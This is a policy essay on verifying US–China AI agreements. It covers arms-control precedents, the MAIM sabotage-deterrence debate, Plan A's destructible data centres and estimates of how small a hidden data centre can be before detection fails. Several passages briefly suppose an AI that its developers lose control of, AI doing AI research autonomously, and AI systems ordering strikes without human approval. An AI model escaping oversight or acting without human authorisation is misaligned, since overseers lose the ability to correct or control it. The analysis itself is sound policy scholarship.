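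Iraq is the most troubling case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organisation. That organisation was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A government that keeps inspectors out of a data centre may likewise be protecting something other than a forbidden training run.

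### Where AI data centres fall

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When use is widespread, inspectors checking one thing will also see many others.

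| | Few uses | Used throughout the economy or the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible with few or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

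Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of them twice because they changed over time. They placed five in the dead zone. The only agreement reached there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing verification system.

Satellites are an example of a technology that moved into the dead zone. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a military one fairly easily. By the late 1970s, when the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the United States to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the hidden military potential of other space systems "makes it impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. It also said that inspections could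 reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the 1970s the superpowers could agree on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the missiles' move into silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets. If better satellites were the main reason, governments that want to limit AI could wait for better sensors. But if the move into silos mattered more, they would have to agree on rules that make permitted and forbidden computing look different, for example by keeping them in separate buildings.

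The distinguishability of AI data centres depends on what a treaty limits. A large data centre is usually as easy to recognise from outside as a battleship was, but the work inside is not, and an operator can switch from civilian to military work by loading a different program. Integration is clearly high, since the same cluster may serve banks, scientists and an intelligence agency. A treaty limiting the number of large data centres would therefore have a fair chance of success, but one limiting what they compute would fall in the dead zone.

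Vaynman and Volpe similarly expect the problem to be insurmountable for military AI, but their evidence is indirect. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data, saying that most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone and that states had little to gain from limiting them anyway. The lack of agreements on computer chips is therefore weak evidence of what states would do if they badly wanted one.

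A treaty can also avoid part of the difficulty by ignoring the line between military and civilian use, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Inspectors would still have to recognise a large training run, but they would not have to work out what the model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a counterpart from the 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. It would have been easy to check, but every economy would have had to do without lorries. The economic cost of a general limit on AI training depends on how much of the economy comes to rely on ever larger models.

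Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to restrict behaviour instead of possession. States could, for instance, agree not to attack each other's satellites without banning the means of attack. Vaynman and Volpe admit that the other side can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for some military uses of AI, but it offers no protection against a secret training run.

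### How better monitoring can backfire

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, tests these ideas on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and an undeclared or unmonitored run of that size would be a violation. The agreement would not cap the size of declared runs. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-resistant records. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what would happen after one.

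Even this modest arrangement would expose sensitive information. To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading company organises its training.

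Daley's main claim is that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. If AI becomes much better at finding forbidden training runs in routine records, it also becomes better at finding everything else in them. A series of totals for chip use looks harmless, but combined with data on power consumption, satellite images and job advertisements, it may reveal when a company starts its big experiments. The other side can also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools. The country under inspection therefore hands over less. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying that made the country withhold data.

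In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the floor (the least access a monitor needs to catch a cheat) and the ceiling (the most access the monitored side can safely allow), because each bit of access reveals more. The room for agreement shrinks if the ceiling falls faster than the floor. Daley makes a good case that this could happen, but offers no measurement to show that it will.

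Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment would separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. Several groups are developing devices that check a chip's work without exposing its secrets. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that filterability would work across a whole verification regime that a hostile state was trying to exploit.

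### Three inspections or seven

Daley begins with a case where the superpowers failed to agree on a much simpler kind of access. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but an underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites, and the main dispute became how many visits they could make each year.

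*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections, based on checking one in five unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Later, the Kennedy administration regarded eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. By February 1963 the official demand was seven and the Soviet offer was two or three, according to TIME's *World test ban chronology*. A misunderstanding had made matters worse. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the Soviet side believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in private talks, held without an interpreter, while Dean insisted that he had offered eight to ten.

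In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Within weeks the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water and required no inspectors. Underground tests remained legal and became routine for the superpowers.

The Soviet motives fit Coe and Vaynman's model closely. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The fear of spying also had a basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way of opening up Soviet society. The treaty itself fits the model too, because it covered only the tests that each side could detect on its own.

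The American numbers support Daley's view that governments decide for themselves how much doubt to accept. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on a watertight verification system. New American data, which later turned out to be wrong, suggested that the experts of 1958 had been too optimistic about distinguishing nuclear tests from earthquakes. In 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology had made the demand for inspections look unjustified.

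The disagreement over four inspections a year was not the only obstacle to a complete test ban. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons, and no number of inspections would have changed their position. Khrushchev gave up his own offer so readily that he may never have wanted inspectors on any terms. The episode shows only that these governments would not accept the access they thought verification required, not that a complete ban was impossible to verify.

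What happened underground is perhaps the more useful warning for AI. Governments that cannot agree on inspections may settle for limits on what they can detect by satellite, such as very large data centres. Developers would then have a reason to move their work into smaller or better hidden data centres.

### Distrust of China and of the nuclear analogy

Some American critics think no design could make an agreement with China work. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect American courts to enforce a treaty and the Chinese Communist Party to prevent its enforcement in China. They also believe China favours limits because it is behind and wants to slow the leader. On verification, they point out that a model can draft a legal document in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory".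 Dodge works at a think tank and Hochberg founded several semiconductor companies, so neither speaks for the US government. By their own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips and chip-making equipment through export controls, which have the advantage of not needing China's consent. But to show how hard AI limits would be to enforce, they cite an alleged scheme to hide the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. These cases are at least as much of a problem for export controls.

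The US government's position has shifted back and forth. In late September 2026 it agreed with China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). About a week later President Trump was turning down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). His refusal is evidence of political resistance, but it is not a finding that an agreement would be impossible to verify, such as the one the Reagan administration gave Congress on anti-satellite weapons.

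In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Checking compliance could be very difficult. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in 2024 about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says that making that statement meaningful would require finding out how each country is building AI into its armed forces, which both keep secret.

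Other critics object to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche criticized it in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. If they are right, nuclear precedents are weaker evidence about AI, whether they encourage supporters of AI limits, like New START and the IAEA, or are failures of diplomacy, like the talks of 1963. But Panda does not reject the comparison entirely, and the companion piece with McKeon includes verification among the areas where nuclear experience still offers useful guidance.

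### Replies to the sceptics

Panda and McKeon warn against judging verification by the worst case. They understand why governments do this, since the more a technology could change, the harder it is to set aside the most frightening scenario. But several past agreements would have failed that test. Under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, countries could slightly exceed the tonnage limits without spies detecting it. The treaties still limited competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led to their collapse.

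The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, is an even better example. The United States had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not itself accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It settled for much less, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect a banned missile as it left, without revealing the details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials knew the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations. The sensor was also an early case of what Daley calls filterability, though it only had to distinguish one type of missile from another.

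The amount of hidden cheating an agreement can survive depends on how much it allows. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret bombs matter less to a rival that has a hundred of its own. By the same reasoning, a treaty that lets both sides keep strong AI models could tolerate more undetected computing than one that holds both sides far below what is technically possible.

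Daley's imaginary agreement goes further. It permits training runs of any size as long as the developer declares them, so a state that hides one gains only surprise. Each side would get some warning of what the other is building and would be less likely to start an expensive emergency programme because of a rumour. To ensure timely warning, Daley wants continuous monitoring and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The former US defence secretary Robert McNamara applied a similar standard to the test ban, arguing that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

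Such a bargain appeals only to governments that expect any lead to be temporary. Daley concedes that a country on the verge of a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is still possible in that case, because the rival could in principle offer concessions on other matters in exchange for the leader's restraint. But it is hard to imagine either the United States or China offering anything worth as much as permanent dominance.

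## The case for deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it

A government that expects AI to make it permanently dominant has little reason to accept a treaty, however good the inspections. Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, would restrain such a government without its consent. The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. A state that knows this may decide that such a project is not worth starting.

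### Why rivals would attack, and how

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They reason that a state with exclusive access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use such AI only for peaceful purposes. The most plausible route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research entirely on its own. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

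Rivals could start by spying on the project, then move on to covert cyberattacks that might corrupt a training run or damage equipment. If those failed, they could physically attack the data centre. The milder steps serve partly as warnings that the rivals are alarmed and willing to go further.

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy targets. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would put into research.

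Governments might therefore attack each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to make this less dangerous:

- Governments explain in advance which AI activities would provoke sabotage, and keep discussing these red lines as the technology changes.
- They make the order of possible responses clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.
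- They avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation.
- They build data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill few civilians.
- They give each other more insight into their projects, at first by tolerating some espionage and later through agreed verification.

The case for asking a state to leave its most valuable computers exposed resembles the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles because a superpower that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

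### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side keeps enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other even after a surprise attack. This deters states from using the weapons but not from owning them. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is meant to stop a state from acquiring superintelligence at all, so an attack has to come before the state has it, not in retaliation for its use. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

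In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that none of them is clearly present for AI.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear red line, the launch of a weapon | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which to act | Fully autonomous AI research is a red line, and vague ones can also deter |
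| The victim sees the attack coming | Projects may be hidden, and their abilities hard to judge | States can spy now and verify later |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace | Fear of sabotage works even if nobody can identify the saboteur |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether this will hold against advanced AI | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
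| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage is untested, and developers can rebuild or move | Current projects are large, fragile and poorly secured |
| Owners keep control of their weapons | Developers may lose control of their AI | This gives other states a further reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | Officials will come to see the stakes, and norms will change |

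A state that threatens sabotage instead of retaliation doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, but attribution is still a problem. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to "communicate rising discomfort" through escalating attacks, but a developer won't recognise a covert cyberattack as a warning if it looks like a technical fault. The developer has to know roughly who attacked and why, which also makes it easier to hit back.

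Wildeford and Delaney see the danger of retaliation as the biggest problem. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and a threat they are afraid to carry out will not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American statements as proof that vague red lines work, since nobody has shut down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But if vague red lines protect the power grid, they may also protect American data centres. The comparison with Iran has the same weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States, China and Russia all do.

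Some critics also doubt the premise that superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal a leading model, and that states may be able to protect enough of their nuclear forces to keep a deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon likewise argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that advanced AI will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. A comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending MAIM, agrees that states have less reason to attack if the gap between them stays small, but warns that a gap of a few months could matter much more once AI research speeds up. By that logic, stealing a rival's model is a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

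### What an attacker would have to know

To act on the threat, a government must know that a project exists, judge how close it is to a decisive result, and find out where to strike, all before the developer has copied the weights elsewhere.

Jason Ross Arnold raises four problems of this kind in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so the critique appeared in his own magazine.)

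Governments may miss a rival's progress if they watch only chips, compute and data centres, which are relatively easy to track. Progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from the same data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built with much less infrastructure than American frontier models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, and a count of DeepSeek's chips would not have predicted it. But R1 only brought DeepSeek close to the American leaders, so it is weaker evidence that a project could become dominant without a conspicuous amount of compute.

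Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow. The agencies need time to collect evidence, agree on what it means and persuade political leaders to act. In the most extreme scenarios, AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or even minutes, too fast for any government to respond.

Frontier AI development is spread across many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, some at several sites. China probably has the easier job of monitoring its rival, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and an authoritarian state can watch its population more closely for spies. One American advantage is that leading Chinese companies often publish their models. The two sides would therefore miss different things, and the one that sees less may be quicker to assume the worst.

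Finally, spying can cause a crisis. An agent who can find out how close a project is to superintelligence can probably also steal what is needed to build it. Both governments would have strong reasons to catch such agents and to spread false information, particularly to make their own projects look less advanced. That would undermine MAIM, which depends on each side being able to see how far the other has progressed.

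If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also overlook a new model design and learn of China's breakthrough too late. A government that strikes on weaker evidence will miss fewer dangerous projects but attack more harmless ones, and only better information can reduce both errors. Arnold also describes how each side, expecting the other to attack if a breakthrough seems near, may decide to attack first.

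### Which objections the reply meets

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but answer that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States that can see little of each other's projects will be afraid anyway, and clear red lines might at least prevent some misunderstandings. They even think that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's AI.

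This defends MAIM against the charge that it created the problem, but does not show that MAIM would solve it. A government can act faster on a mistaken report if it has already prepared cyberattacks, told its officials that a rival's AI research may amount to an act of war, and persuaded its public that sabotage is legitimate. MAIM improves stability only if clearer communication prevents more attacks than this readiness causes, and neither side of the debate has evidence about which effect is larger.

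David Abecassis objected that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". Even months may not be enough if the state threatening to disable the project notices the recursion late.

Their main red line makes late detection more likely. Only fully autonomous AI research crosses it, and companies may get there gradually. A company could hand AI a little more of the research each month without its rivals ever seeing an unmistakable violation. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the law often uses vague standards such as "reasonable", and that a vague threat can deter. But courts usually examine the facts before they punish anyone, while a government deciding whether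 to sabotage a data centre may have only fragments of evidence.

To address the shortage of evidence, they propose more transparency, including checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They argue that the fear of sabotage gives states a motive to accept such measures, and that a voluntary halt would be worthless unless others could detect and stop a violation. An agreement might plausibly come about this way, but MAIM in its more stable form still needs much of the access that Coe and Vaynman found rivals reluctant to grant.

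### Whether the threat would deter

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether a rival would stop even if it believed the threat. They observe that a state that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose if someone sabotaged it. It may therefore see little harm in continuing.

A simple calculation brings out the point. Let p be the chance that sabotage stops the project, V the value of success, and C the additional loss from suffering sabotage instead of stopping voluntarily. Continuing pays, on average, if

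(1 − p) × V > p × C

If C is close to zero, the state can expect to gain by continuing unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, the threat deters only when C is at least a ninth of V. A cyberattack that ruins a training run adds little to C, since the chips survive and the developer can start again. A missile strike makes C much larger because it destroys chips that the state could have used for something else. Threatening a strike is therefore more likely to deter, but governments will also be more afraid to carry it out.

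Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if the rival continues its project. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which leaves less for research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all demands for openness and ignored the first acts of sabotage, other states would know that it was intent on dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any government would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected other states to respond with sabotage.

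These are good reasons to think that sabotage could delay a project, but weaker reasons to think that the threat would make sabotage unnecessary, which is what deterrence usually means. This matters for hidden projects because a state that the threat fails to deter has a strong reason to hide its work instead of abandoning it.

Rehman and colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider them self-defence against a state that is itself trying to dominate everyone else. Whether that description fits depends on the project. An attack on a secret attempt to build overwhelming weapons is easier to justify than an attack on a data centre that turns out to have been running chatbots.

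The leading state might also reject MAIM altogether. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centres and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would be the worst outcome for a rival trying to monitor American AI, because the most important data centres would become harder to see inside and more dangerous to attack.

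### Destruction written into a treaty

Plan A, the scenario for an American–Chinese agreement in *AI 2040*, uses the threat of destruction to enforce the agreement. Both countries would deliberately place most of their computing where the other could destroy it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes this "mutually assured compute destruction" as a version of MAIM, but under the treaty the two countries would agree on what counts as a violation and build their data centres to be easy to destroy from the outset. They would also learn about each other's work mainly from published research and monitored data centres, so they would have less need for spies.

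In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained the purpose of destroying the new data centres. Under the plan, the world keeps building AI chips while holding back the riskiest research, so if the agreement collapsed, a race to superintelligence would go much faster than if nobody had ever agreed to slow down. Destroying the new data centres would return both countries to roughly where they had started.

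Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster runaway AI progress would be as compute grows. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, every tenfold increase makes runaway progress about five times as fast, so it would be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheating state could also start using every published algorithm that the agreement had declared too dangerous, all at once.

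The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's quickly and without killing anyone. The chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country, which could shut them down by withholding the messages or, if necessary, bomb the buildings. A strike on a site with no people in it, in a third country, would be less likely to start a war than a strike on Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

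This solves some of MAIM's problems. The attacker knows where the declared data centres are, and the victim knows who attacked and why. But the arrangement covers only the data centres that states declare. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. If 1 per cent of the 2033 stock were outside the system, that hidden share would equal all the compute in the world when the agreement began. States would then need a very accurate count of chips as well as the threat to destroy known sites.

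Forethought sees three ways the threat could fail. Detecting a violation might take days, during which the cheating state could finish the work or copy its results to safety. The cheating state might also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought worries most that the other side might see the violation and still decide not to act.

If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres, but it should expect to lose its own in return. MAD relies on fear of such an exchange to stop both sides from attacking, but under Plan A the same fear protects the country that cheats, because it discourages the other from attacking in response.

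Punishing the violation would leave China further behind the United States. In the scenario's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, beyond the other's reach. The United States has 80 per cent of these and China has 8 per cent, so if each destroyed the rest of the other's compute, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. The two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy, or the cheat could soon rebuild. China would have a reason to carry out the punishment only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than economic ruin.

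As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone checked it. It would also be hard to reconcile with the agreement between Trump and Xi that humans must stay involved in major military decisions.

Forethought's other proposal is to limit chips and allow slow progress in algorithms, so that a collapse of the agreement would be less explosive. But better algorithms are more likely than chips to leak to covert projects, so this kind of agreement would increase the danger from hidden data centres while reducing the danger from known ones.

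*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American experts think the method should be banned, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents shout and bargain until Xi gives in. The plan's defenders answer that they are willing to consider better procedures, and that openness combined with the threat of destruction would still improve on the present.

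The critique also points out that a government could use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both sides' data centres. Dangerous AI research may be harder to prove than a missile attack, which radar can detect, because the evidence may be the opinions of experts who disagree. A government accused of cheating could therefore plausibly say that its rival had invented the accusation.

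*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that vulnerable data centres might invite attack or seizure in a crisis, because each side would want to act before it lost its own. The superpowers made their nuclear forces more stable by making them hard to destroy, for example by using submarines, whereas Plan A would make data centres easier to destroy. Mongolia and Canada might also be unwilling to host such data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

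### Threats and alternatives in 2026

By September 2026 the idea of attacking a rival's AI project had entered American policy debate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a report in which a former Obama-era national security adviser raises the possibility of striking Chinese data centres and calls for the United States to begin preparing drills. The proposal comes from a former official, so it is not a threat by the US government, but Chinese planners may find it hard to be sure of that, especially if the drills take place.

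That month, China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky 2026, *We're all going to die?*). This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that security officials would come to see a rival's AI as a threat. The minister's statement falls well short of a red line, since it does not specify which AI projects China would refuse to tolerate or what China would do about them.

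Two of the RAND critics have since proposed ways to make such threats less necessary. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt, so that the country could survive AI-related attacks and continue its research. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

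Resilience conflicts with the proposal in MAIM that states leave their AI projects vulnerable, and a rival that relies on sabotage might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. But a resilient state needs to know less about what the other side is doing. If it expects to withstand the worst effects of a rival's breakthrough, it can tolerate missing some hidden data centres and can wait for better evidence before it attacks one. How much it could safely miss depends on what a hidden project could achieve, and nobody can promise that a country would survive an attack by a superintelligence.

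## How large a data centre can escape detection

A government that tolerates some hidden data centres still needs to know how large the ones it misses could be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate the size at which each detection method stops working. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into monitoring known data centres, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips already hidden. As better algorithms make it possible to break the rules with smaller sites, monitoring and chip tracking become more expensive but remain possible. The search for hidden chips eventually fails, because small data centres look much like other buildings and there are far more buildings of that size to check. If chip tracking worked perfectly, states would need to search only once, when the agreement began, since no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards.

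### From 100,000 chips to 100

Cooling equipment is usually the best clue that a building is a data centre, and the equipment a site needs depends on its size. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of data centres that nobody has tried to hide. The power draw figure for the largest comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Building | Do satellites work? | Do aircraft work? | Do power records work? |
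|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Long rows of cooling towers or chillers | Large hall or campus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | About 2,000 m² | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Small or mid-sized commercial building | No | Partly | Partly |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 12-metre container | No | No | No |

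An analyst looking at a 10 MW data centre would usually see cooling equipment sized for a much larger building. Sites of this size usually remove heat with tall cooling towers, which evaporate water, or with large water-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers would fit into 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

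That mismatch disappears at 1 MW. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with fans, the same as those on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the outdoor units resemble the packaged air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, which helps in some ambiguous cases. But their images show only the outside, and the states most able to build a large secret site can also close their airspace.

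Electricity records can help reveal a data centre because its demand stays nearly flat, while most buildings use less power at night. However, aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 10 MW site therefore stands out in the records but is not recognisable as an AI data centre, while a 100 kW site does not stand out among millions of ordinary customers.

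Deliberate concealment makes detection much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites, aircraft and power records would each work only partly against a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that none would work on its own at 10,000 or below. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites between 10,000 and 100,000. They estimate that about a million chips have not been traced to an owner, which sets a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden site. They based their judgements about detection on the equipment that each size of site requires, not on attempts to find concealed sites, and they say that concealment needs more study.

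Strict treaties would be hard to enforce even under the estimates that assume no concealment. Inspectors enforcing the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have to find clusters of a thousand chips within weeks, and clusters that small can't be found by satellite.

### The test behind the 10 MW limit

Satellites get a "yes" at 10,000 H100-equivalents largely because of one experiment, Joshua Clymer's 2025 Data Center Classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the two smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites the sample contained or how often the program mistook another building for a data centre.

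A perfect score above 10 MW means little unless the size of the sample is known. If there were ten such sites, a program that misses a quarter of all large data centres would still find all ten about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10). If there were thirty, a program that misses one in ten would find them all about 4 per cent of the time. The four failures are also weak evidence, because a program that finds 40 per cent of small data centres would miss four in a row 13 per cent of the time.

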